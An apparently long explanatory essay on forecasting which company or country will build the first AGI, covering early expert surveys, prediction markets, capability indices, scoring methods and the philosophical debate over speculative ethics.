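Even a forecast of which country will build AGI first can be hard to score. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed DeepMind as a British project because it was based in London, and listed the United States as a partner country. Google, an American company, owned DeepMind then and still does. If Google DeepMind builds the first AGI, a forecaster who said Britain and one who said the United States could both claim to have been right, unless the resolution criteria specify whether the staff's location or the owner's counts.

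The inventories were weaker on China. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2017 edition describes all six China-based projects as small, but adds that some belonged to large organisations with the resources to expand quickly. The searches were mainly in English, so they may have missed other projects there, though not DeepSeek, which didn't exist yet.

In 2020, nine AGI projects had a Chinese leader or partner, and six of those also involved the United States. Fitzgerald and colleagues took this as a sign that the relationship between the two countries was more cooperative than competitive. That judgement has held up poorly, as by 2025 Bloomberg Government reported that technology companies in the two countries were investing hundreds of billions of dollars to outdo each other.

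### Technical approach

Most people in the AGI-09 survey expected the first AGI to combine several paradigms, such as neural networks, logic, probability theory and evolutionary learning. Among single techniques, probability theory had the most support. Today's systems instead get most of their general ability from one very large neural network. A generous judge could still say that they combine approaches, since a language model can run programs, search for information and keep notes.

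In the 2011 poll, 32 people predicted how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a brain. Eight chose a machine extremely close to biology, such as a brain emulation, 12 chose one substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose something completely artificial. If all three answers were equally popular among such people, a sample of 32 would split at least this unevenly about 60% of the time.

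So far the eight who expected something like a brain emulation look wrong. The other 24 are impossible to score, even if everyone accepts that today's models are AGI, because judges could reasonably call a language model either "substantially inspired by biology" or "completely artificial". Its units loosely resemble neurons, but it learns by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text, which is not how anyone teaches a child.

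Müller and Bostrom's respondents could choose any number of 17 options. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine modules for abilities such as memory and planning, tied for second with methods drawn from computational neuroscience, at 42% each. Neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%.

Large language models depend on neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets together. More than a third of respondents chose each of these, which is respectable for 2012 and 2013, and the gaps between the leading options are small for a survey of this size. But the published totals don't show how many people chose all three. The share could be anywhere from zero to 35.5%, and would be about 5% if the choices were independent.

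In autumn 2012, shortly before the first survey invitations went out, a neural network trained on a large set of pictures using graphics processors won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. About 60% of respondents still left neural networks off their lists. Of all respondents, 32.5% chose the option of a method completely unknown at the time, and they could still be right if AGI needs a new idea.

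Some people in the field still rejected the approach in 2020. According to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), Ben Goertzel thought that the companies behind OpenAI and DeepMind were wasting resources on "intellectual dead ends" and that his own company's software could close the gap to AGI. He had co-written the AGI-09 survey and led two of the projects in the inventory, so he knew the alternatives as well as almost anyone. Six years later, the work he dismissed has produced the most general AI systems in existence, though he could still be right that it will stop short of AGI.

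### First large uses

No survey included a question about what people would first use AGI for. One respondent at AGI-09 predicted that within thirty years computers would probably be able to do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers for pennies an hour. That period ends in 2039. The respondent didn't say which profession's work would be handed over first, but programming has been among the first kinds of work people hand over to AI on a large scale.

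Sandberg and Bostrom asked respondents for milestones that would mean human-level machine intelligence was at most five years away. Several named emulating an animal's brain, from a mouse's to a monkey's. One named winning an Oxford Union-style debate, and another named an AI that was a human-level AI researcher. One respondent's suggestions included artificial computer scientists that develop very useful new algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve arguably reached that milestone in May 2025. If so, this respondent's answer implies human-level machine intelligence by May 2030.

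In the 2020 inventory, 38 projects said their AGI was meant to benefit humanity, 26 said it was meant to advance knowledge, and only three mentioned profit, though 45 belonged to companies. DeepMind named climate change and healthcare among the problems it hoped to tackle. These aims gave little indication that coding would become the first large source of income, though they may still describe what AGI eventually does.

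Some of the smaller companies were more specific. Core AI, in Australia, was working on managing space habitats and providing long-term companionship. Curious AI, a Finnish company that probably had no more than about 15 staff, wanted to build "a digital co-worker" that could do human-level knowledge work. That is closer to what OpenAI and Anthropic now sell than the uses DeepMind was describing. But a forecaster who trusted Curious AI's idea of the product would still have had to guess that a different company would build it.

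## Methods for forecasting who will be first

The surveys of 2009 to 2013 each questioned a small group of people only once. Forecasters now have more sources. Websites combine the estimates of volunteers, who can update them at any time. Traders bet on AI companies, and research groups question panels of experts every month or measure the companies' models directly.

Extending a trend can work very well. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. In 1995 they correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But the trend didn't show that IBM would build the program, and a good deal of AI forecasting has the same limitation.

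### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) invites anyone with an account to give each developer a probability. The site combines the answers and gives recent ones more weight. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was the favourite at each of these points in the question's first ten months:

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
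|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 34.6% | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI | 21.2% | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic | 18.2% | 17.7% | 26.4% |
| Everyone else | 26.0% | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| Number of forecasters | 61 | 61 | 78 |

The Metaculus forecast barely changed between August and November, and the number of forecasters stayed the same. By June, Anthropic's probability had risen by almost nine percentage points, with most of the gain coming from the smaller contenders, and the combined probability for the three leading companies had risen from 74% to 81%. Seventeen more people had joined by then, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from forecasters changing their minds and how much from newcomers who already favoured Anthropic.

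A company outside the top three could still reach AGI first. On another Metaculus question, 41 forecasters gave roughly even odds that, before 2030, at least two new labs would join the leaders within two years of their founding. This is consistent with the low figure for "everyone else", because a new company can join the leaders without being the first to reach AGI.

Forecasters are much surer about the type of organisation that will be first. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a for-profit corporation an 87% chance and a government project 11%. MaxR asked about universities in *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, and 92 forecasters gave them a 4% chance. In the 2011 conference poll, by contrast, industry, academia and the military had about equal support.

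The forecasts for each type of developer come from separate questions, so forecasters don't have to make them add up to 100%. In about October 2024 they were 89% for a for-profit corporation, 10% for a government project, 10% for a non-profit and 4% for a university, which total 113%. Some of the excess is legitimate, because an organisation such as OpenAI can fit more than one category.

The crowd is also small. By the second half of 2026, 98 people had answered the question about the first developer, compared with about 1,900 for the question about AGI's date. They have little reason to update their answers. The question closes on December 31, 2075, though Metaculus can settle it earlier if AGI arrives. One of the site's scores counts only the forecast that stood on August 11, 2025, four days after the question opened.

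### Scoring the June 2026 forecast

The Brier score gives a sense of how much the crowd claims to know. In June 2026 the forecast had Alphabet at 33.1%, Anthropic at 26.4%, OpenAI at 21.6% and "Other" at 10.5%. Two more options had 8.4% between them, and the calculation below treats them as one outcome. If Alphabet builds the first AGI, the score will be:

(1 − 0.331)² + 0.264² + 0.216² + 0.105² + 0.084² = 0.58

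The same calculation gives 0.72 if Anthropic is first and 0.81 if OpenAI is. Somebody who knew nothing and gave each of the five outcomes 20% would score 0.80 whoever won. A win for OpenAI would therefore make the crowd look very slightly worse than ignorance, although it had OpenAI among its three favourites. (A win for "Other" would cost it 1.03.)

If the June probabilities are exactly right, the crowd's expected score is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, or 0.76. That is barely better than 0.80, so even a perfectly calibrated crowd would be claiming only a little knowledge of who will be first. The forecasters aren't at fault, since an honest forecast of a close race has to give the contenders similar probabilities. The forecast about the type of organisation is far more informative. If the probability of a for-profit corporation is 87%, the expected score is 0.23, compared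 with 0.50 for a coin toss.

Forecasts of who will build the first AGI can be scored against only one outcome. If Alphabet builds it first, a forecaster who gave Alphabet 90% will look much better than the crowd, but observers won't be able to tell whether that forecaster had insight or was lucky.

### What the betting markets pay out on

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if something happens. A contract that costs 30 cents and pays a dollar implies a chance of about 30%, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can make money by correcting it.

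In November 2025, the 60 traders betting play money in Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave OpenAI and Microsoft a 29% chance, Google 24%, Anthropic 12% and governments 9%. Universities, independent researchers and non-profits had a combined 0.7%. Forecasters on Metaculus put Alphabet well ahead of OpenAI that month. The Information reported at around the same time that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two Manifold markets, so traders on the same site could disagree about who was ahead.

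Some of the disagreement may come from the rules. If nobody has reached AGI by 2030, the Manifold market pays out on whoever has made the most progress. A trader who expects AGI in 2040 is therefore betting on who will be ahead at the end of 2029, which could easily be a different company from the one that reaches AGI first. The winner must also have revealed its AGI to the public.

Real money wouldn't necessarily improve the prices of contracts that take years to pay out. A trader who is certain that a contract is worth 20% more than its price will earn less than 4% a year if the payout is five years away. Most investors can earn more elsewhere, so a wrong price can last for a long time.

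Kalshi, where people bet real money, has a market on when a company will achieve AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the price in June 2026 implied a 64% chance before 2029 and a 73% chance before 2031. Metaculus's median forecast that month was February 2033. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because Kalshi's contract pays when a company explicitly states that it has achieved AGI, whether or not it has. *Forecasting AGI* makes this point about a similar market on OpenAI. A company might announce AGI as marketing, so even a correctly priced contract would probably overstate the chance that AGI exists.

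The wording also affects who can win. Kalshi's rules exclude phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI". On a strict reading, they also exclude Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" and Jensen Huang's declaration that AGI had arrived, because Huang didn't say that Nvidia had achieved it. Anthropic should be at a disadvantage in any market on announcements, because its chief executive dislikes the term "AGI". Yet the 11 traders in Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each a 14% chance of announcing AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12%. Such similar numbers suggest that the traders hadn't thought much about how the companies differ.

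Despite its title, Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* resolves "yes" if either country announces AGI, so its price of 60% doesn't indicate which will be first. Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling* (2024) is more useful. Its 88 traders gave a 67% chance that AGI will come from a company that mainly sells access to a model through a programming interface. This fits the evidence that the companies aiming at AGI fund the work by selling unfinished versions. But the category is broader than it sounds, because the rules include Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

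### Betting on who leads now

Traders bet far more on which company will have the best model at the end of a month or year. On Polymarket, another site where people bet real money, they traded $36 million on the December 2025 market alone. These markets settle according to Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking users to compare their answers. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), Google won on Polymarket every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September 2026, and Google won again in October. On November 24, traders gave Google a 97% chance of winning that month.

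OpenAI didn't win the Polymarket betting once between August 2025 and October 2026. However, its models set records on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, in August, October and December 2025 and in February, March and April 2026. In March, Polymarket paid people who had bet on Anthropic, while OpenAI held the record on Epoch's index. Somebody who used the betting results to judge who was closest to AGI would have dismissed the company that led Epoch's index for most of that period.

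Small differences in the rules can decide who gets paid. Polymarket's contracts name a company, while Kalshi's name a model, and in October none of the three models that Kalshi listed came first. For December, Kalshi will check the leaderboard at 10 a.m. and Polymarket at noon. If two companies are tied even on unrounded scores, Polymarket picks the winner alphabetically, which favours Anthropic over Google and OpenAI.

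These markets at least settle, so people can score them. In Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, traders at one point gave OpenAI 39%, Google 21% and Anthropic 18%, with the rest divided among five other options. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at the end of the year. The traders' forecast has a Brier score of 0.82, where lower is better. An even spread over all eight options would have scored 0.875. The traders did slightly better despite favouring the wrong company because they gave so little probability to the five least likely options.

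Forecasts for 2026 have a mixed record so far. In January, forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) gave Google a 41% chance of ranking first on November 13, OpenAI 20% and Anthropic 13%. Google won the October market and was leading on November 24, so it probably ranked first on November 13 too, but few of these forecasters can have expected Anthropic to lead for most of the year. At about the same time, Kalshi prices on Solflare implied a 51% chance that Google's Gemini would be first at the end of 2026, with xAI's Grok second favourite at 24%. Grok won no month on Polymarket from January to October.

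Such forecasts can also be very unstable. On a similar question about May 2026, Good Judgment Open forecasters raised Anthropic's probability by 14 percentage points in one day and cut OpenAI's by nearly 13. New evidence might justify a shift that large, but a few people joining a small crowd can also cause one.

A specific test of general ability may be a better stand-in for AGI than a measure of popularity. The 22 traders in Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had OpenAI at 32%, Anthropic at 26% and Google at 23%. In April 2026 the market's creator was leaning towards excluding software that third parties had built around a model, such as Nvidia's AVO, but hadn't decided, so the traders were betting partly on that decision.

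### How forecasters have done on AI questions

Some of the best evidence on skilled forecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

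Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, the specialists had given what happened an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Their worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, a result the specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

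Specialists and superforecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology, since both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. The Institute points out that many of the questions suited simple rules because they were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

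The Olympiad also shows why a question about who was first can be hard to settle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-level results within days of each other. OpenAI announced first, but it had arranged its own marking, while the contest's official markers had graded Google DeepMind's answers. A forecaster who correctly predicted the breakthrough could still have lost a bet on the winner because of how the question defined a valid result.

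The Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Forecasting skill may still help over long periods, but this result leaves no obvious way to choose between forecasters who disagree about the first AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that answers new questions every month for three years. According to the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

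A reader's comment on the results explains why this was less dramatic than five years of progress in a few weeks. The set had only 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved only one, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, so it added only two to the number that some model could do. The experts were still far too cautious, but the small test exaggerates by how much.

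People who follow AI closely can do much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, who were mostly junior AI professionals and mostly expected very capable AI soon. Their median forecast for a set of extremely hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They overestimated the result on a set of real programming problems, forecasting 88% when it was 80.9%, and greatly underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test, forecasting 62% when it was 82%.

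The survey respondents' biggest mistake was underestimating revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. One cause was an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even with the right starting figure.

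This mistake matters more for forecasting the first developer than any of the benchmark scores, because revenue helps pay for training. Anthropic's revenue had been growing much faster than OpenAI's, so anyone who assumed threefold growth for both would have been roughly right about OpenAI and far too low for Anthropic. Even a forecaster who predicted AI capabilities well could have missed that Anthropic was catching up.

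*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, recommends tracking how accurate forecasts are on similar questions that will be settled sooner. Useful questions for forecasting where AGI will first arise would include which company will have the most computing power in a year, or which will be first to automate a specified part of AI research.

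According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus compared teams of AI systems with its best human forecasters in four quarterly tournaments, and the humans won all four. The best humans were still ahead of individual systems in May 2026. If the trends continue, AI systems will match them between November 2026 and June 2027. But these contests use questions that resolve fairly quickly, and a system that forecasts elections and prices well could still be poor at forecasting something that has never happened. Google's model might also be biased when asked whether Google will be first.

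### Computing power and capability scores

Instead of collecting opinions, a forecaster can measure companies' resources, such as their computing power. Data from Epoch AI show that picking the company with the most computing power is a poor way to predict who will be first, even though few organisations can afford to train the best models.

Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, released a month later. Grok 4 apparently took more than seven times as much computation, but GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch's index, 150.0 to 147.4. Epoch labels both computing estimates speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

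The scores for another pair are more certain. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, took nearly 90 times as many. R1 scored 139.3 and Grok 3 scored 138.7, a tie given the uncertainty. R1 did so well partly because DeepSeek had trained it to work through problems step by step. Computing power is a reasonable guide to which developers could compete, but a poor guide to which of them is ahead.

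Capability scores are more direct, but the lead is often too small to measure. OpenAI held the record on Epoch's index in October 2025, Google took it in November, OpenAI regained it in December, and Anthropic took it in June 2026, when its Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's best model scored 161.7. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so nobody could say with confidence which model was better. In November 2026 Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2, which had set a new record earlier that month.

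Revisions to the data can even change which company led in the past. In one version of Epoch's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has 152.0, so Google was still ahead at the end of 2025. In a later version, which scores GPT-5.2 Pro separately, that model has 155.1 and Gemini 3 Pro has 153.1, so OpenAI was ahead. A forecast of who would lead in December 2025 could therefore count as right or wrong depending on when someone checked.

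Leads also don't last. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the Anthropic model of that name ranked second out of 148 when it came out in November 2025, but later ranked 65th out of 248, tied with four others. The index leaves out unreleased models, so a company that holds back its best model longer than its rivals do will look further behind than it is.

The measurements are more helpful for forecasting which country will be first. By Epoch's index, American developers made every frontier model from 2023 onwards, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. If AGI had arrived at a random moment in that period, an American developer would almost certainly have been first.

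A gap in scores and a gap in time can give very different impressions, and the gap in time matters more in a race to be first. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek's best model scored 144.6 on Epoch's index and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. That isn't a huge difference on a scale where several American models are within a few points of each other. But the record had been rising by about 15 points a year, so the difference amounted to about six months of progress. A lead of that length may therefore be consistent with the headline of an article about Stanford's annual report on AI, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026).

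The gap depends on policy as well as engineering. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies enforced their limits on chip exports and stopped Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs, they might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial reason to favor these measures, though its argument may still be right. Either way, a forecast of which country will be first has to include a forecast of what governments will do.

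### Combining the evidence about each company

A forecaster who doesn't trust any single measure can combine several. At the start of 2026, a forecaster at the company FutureSearch did this for the question of who would lead at the end of the year. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks five companies from first to fifth on their models, data, computing power, talent and use of AI in their own research:

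| | Models | Data | Computing power | Talent | Automation of research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average, but the forecaster picked Anthropic because talent and automation seemed more important than the other factors. If each of those two counts *w* times as much as each of the others, Google's total is 4 + 6*w* and Anthropic's is 11 + 2*w*. The lower total wins, so Anthropic comes out ahead when *w* is more than 1.75.

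Nobody knows whether the right weight is above or below 1.75, so the table can't settle whether Google or Anthropic is more likely to be first. It does show that people who disagree about the two are probably disagreeing about whether AI will soon do most AI research, which would favour Anthropic, or chips will remain the main constraint, which would favour Google. Ranks also hide how large the differences are, since the company ranked second in computing power could have 95% as much as the leader or half as much.

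The forecast has partly come true. In November 2026, Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI at the top of Epoch's index, but Google led on Arena. Anthropic reached that level on Epoch's index despite ranking last for data and computing power, which is some evidence for giving those two factors less weight.

### Why "who" depends on "when"

All these methods describe the present better than they predict who will be ahead when AGI arrives. A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly a current lead can become less useful for predicting who will be ahead later. Suppose three companies are competing, and each year the leader has a 60% chance of staying ahead and a 20% chance of losing its lead to each of the other two.

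Today's leader then has a 60% chance of being ahead in a year. It can be ahead in two years either by keeping the lead twice or by losing it and winning it back:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

For the third year, the same reasoning gives 0.44 × 0.6 + 0.56 × 0.2, or about 0.38. After five years the probability is 0.34, hardly more than the one-in-three chance each company would have if nobody knew who was ahead today.

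Now suppose two forecasters agree on all of this, and also that whoever is ahead when AGI becomes possible will build it first. One expects AGI in a year and gives today's leader a 60% chance of building it first. The other expects it in five years and gives the same company 34%. Their forecasts differ only because they expect AGI at different times. A forecaster who thinks both dates equally likely should give the leader the average, 47%.

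In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median date for AGI was February 2033. Later that year, they moved it to November 2030. In this model, a change like that barely affects who is likely to be first, because the leader's chance is 35% after four years and 33% after seven. A change from three years to one would matter a great deal. If Sam Altman is right that OpenAI will have an internal AGI by the end of 2026, almost nothing matters to the forecast except which company has the best unreleased model now.

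The model leaves out a lot, including new competitors and differences in how well the three companies catch up. Some have advantages that outlast any one AI model. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and doesn't depend on another company's data centres. If such advantages help it regain the lead more often than its rivals, its chance of being ahead in the distant future could be well over a third, whoever is ahead today. That may be why Metaculus forecasters have kept Alphabet as their favourite while other companies' models have held the record.

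The 60% is also a guess. On Epoch's index, the record passed between companies three times between October 2025 and June 2026, which suggests that a lead is hard to keep. But if a company's best model helps it build the next one faster than its rivals can, its chance of keeping the lead each year might rise to 90%, and each rival would have a 5% chance of taking it. The company would then have a 74% chance of being ahead after three years and a 63% chance after five.

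A forecast of who will be first therefore combines guesses about when AGI will arrive, how long leads last and which advantages endure. Alphabet's 33% on Metaculus averages the forecasts of people who may disagree about all three. It would be more useful to ask forecasters who will be first if AGI arrives by the end of 2028, and who if it arrives after 2035. Their answers to the first question could also be partly checked within a few years.

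## Whether speculation that cannot be checked is worth doing

Events should eventually show whether a forecast of which company will build AGI first was right. Many other claims about AGI's origin may never have a useful test, because nobody has said what would count as AGI, the answer would come too late, or no event could prove the claim wrong. Some philosophers think such speculation does harm, mainly by taking attention away from existing problems. Others reply that people have to imagine a technology before they can prepare for it.

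### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, attacked what he called speculative ethics. His targets were people who debated what nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, might do to human beings, such as making them immortal or letting machines read their thoughts. He thought they kept making the same slide, which he illustrated with research on ageing:

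1. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Nordmann accepts this as perfectly legitimate.
2. The discussion moves on to murder and the "if" drops out. Nobody asks how likely the treatment is.
3. Anyone who doubts that the research can succeed is now complicit in murder, and everyone has a duty to support it, however remote its chances.

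Nordmann worded the last step himself. Aubrey de Grey, the campaigner he cites, says only that he sees no difference between preventing a death with medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

Speculation about AGI can slide in a similar way. Suppose someone says that if AGI grew out of a trading program, it might manipulate people for profit. Others start to discuss what this AGI will do, and then somebody demands limits on trading software. Nobody in this discussion has asked whether AGI is likely to come from trading software, and the evidence so far suggests it isn't.

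Nordmann thought that graphs of accelerating progress made the slide easier. He cites a workshop's draft minutes on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using brain signals. The devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. They had not reached it even in 2023, when two research teams reported implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann was right to distrust the date, although the improvement was enormous.

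Nordmann's criticism of forecasts about AI has aged less well. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that people had no better grounds for assuming that AI was impossible or thousands of years away than for assuming the opposite. He concluded that it was important to consider that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as a reason to take something seriously, and compared this to the way creationists shift the burden of proof. Twenty years later, the heads of leading AI companies say that AGI is close or already here, so the possibility deserved attention even if Bostrom's inference was weak.

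Nordmann also thinks a vision of the future deserves scrutiny if it already underlies funded research. AGI now meets that test, since companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on systems that they hope will become AGI. He would still want people to ask why they should accept what the developers promise, rather than debate life after AGI. Asking who is building AGI, with whose money and for what use, is fairly close to what he recommends.

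### Whether speculation crowds out present problems

Nordmann's other main complaint is that ethical concern is scarce and speculation wastes it. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) gave the example of ethicists who discussed mind-reading machines while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which doctors already used to treat Parkinson's disease and which could alter patients' moods and even their personalities. A nanotechnology book's editors had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the time taken from other questions.

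Critics of AGI make much the same complaint. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender published a well-known version in *Scientific American* in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) summarises this line of criticism as the claim that talk of AI destroying humanity diverts attention from harms AI has demonstrably caused, and suits the technology companies. Also in 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues have more recently argued that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms harder to see.

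These critics mainly object to predictions of catastrophe. Their complaint would also apply to speculation about where AGI will first arise if it took up the time of the same regulators, researchers and journalists.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, some people read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In one experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result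 just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger experiment that followed.

This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a limited amount of worry. It has little bearing on Nordmann and Rip's complaint, which is about what specialists choose to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still open questions.

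*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in the critics' argument. Talk of catastrophe may have increased investment in AI, for example, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people worry. Even if the talk did increase investment, the critics would still have to show that this drew attention away from present harms. They could be right about regulators, whose time is limited, but they haven't yet proved it.

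### Speculation as exploration

In 2008, the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that avoiding speculative questions would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, how much good can come from working on a question matters more than how speculative it is. An unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

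Roache's answer is compatible with Nordmann's point that attention is scarce, since she proposes a different way to allocate it. But comparing the value of two questions requires at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is. People who speculate about AGI's origin often have no such idea, and if they imagine a terrible enough outcome, they will rank the question about it first however unlikely it is.

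Armin Grunwald, who studies the effects of technology, proposed treating this work as exploratory philosophy instead of speculative ethics. Ethical advice about a future technology rests on assumptions about the future, so people should examine those assumptions before acting on the advice. Hannah Maslen similarly argues, in a piece for the Oxford Martin School, that the more people have to guess about a technology's features, the more they should keep to theory and avoid practical recommendations. Even Nordmann does not object to imaginary cases that help people think about what they value, as long as nobody mistakes them for foresight.

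hairyfigment's list of possible AGI origins from 2015 is a good example of what exploration can achieve. Most of the eight guesses have done badly as forecasts. But the thread also raised the question of whether an AGI would keep the goals of the product it came from, and researchers have since run experiments that bear on it, such as training a model to write insecure code. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation partly on these grounds, because it lets people raise questions that they might otherwise never ask. The thread's questions were worth having, but a regulator who had acted on its guesses would have been watching the wrong companies.

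### Planning without agreed probabilities

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defends AGI forecasts on practical grounds. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even though they may disagree about how likely it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle without preparation. RAND recommends using AGI forecasts in the same way.

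RAND mainly considers when AGI will arrive, but its advice also applies to who will build it. A government might consider three possibilities: an American company builds AGI first, a Chinese company does, or a criminal group steals a nearly finished model and completes it. Officials who can test models for dangerous abilities would be useful in all three cases, while an agreement for early access to one company's models would be most useful if that company came first. Planners can make this comparison without agreeing on how likely each case is.

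Planners still can't avoid probabilities altogether, because somebody has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. They don't have the staff to prepare for every origin that anyone could imagine. RAND warns, in line with Nordmann's argument, that people can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, and that resources spent on speculative scenarios are unavailable for present problems.

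RAND also gives several reasons to distrust the forecasts. The most basic is that no AGI forecast has had a final test, so nobody has a track record. Skill at short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject but not forecasting, superforecasters know forecasting but not the subject, and nobody knows whose opinion should count for more. RAND cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

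The measurements behind the forecasts have problems too. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, and researchers expected it to stay difficult. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to the 90% expected of human experts. But when researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that some of the questions may have been in its training data. Scores can be hard to interpret even without this problem, because a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

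Forecasters and testers also depend on the companies they are assessing. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score. RAND wants forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but this is hard to achieve. RAND's own researchers disclose that models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their text, though people directed, checked and revised the work.

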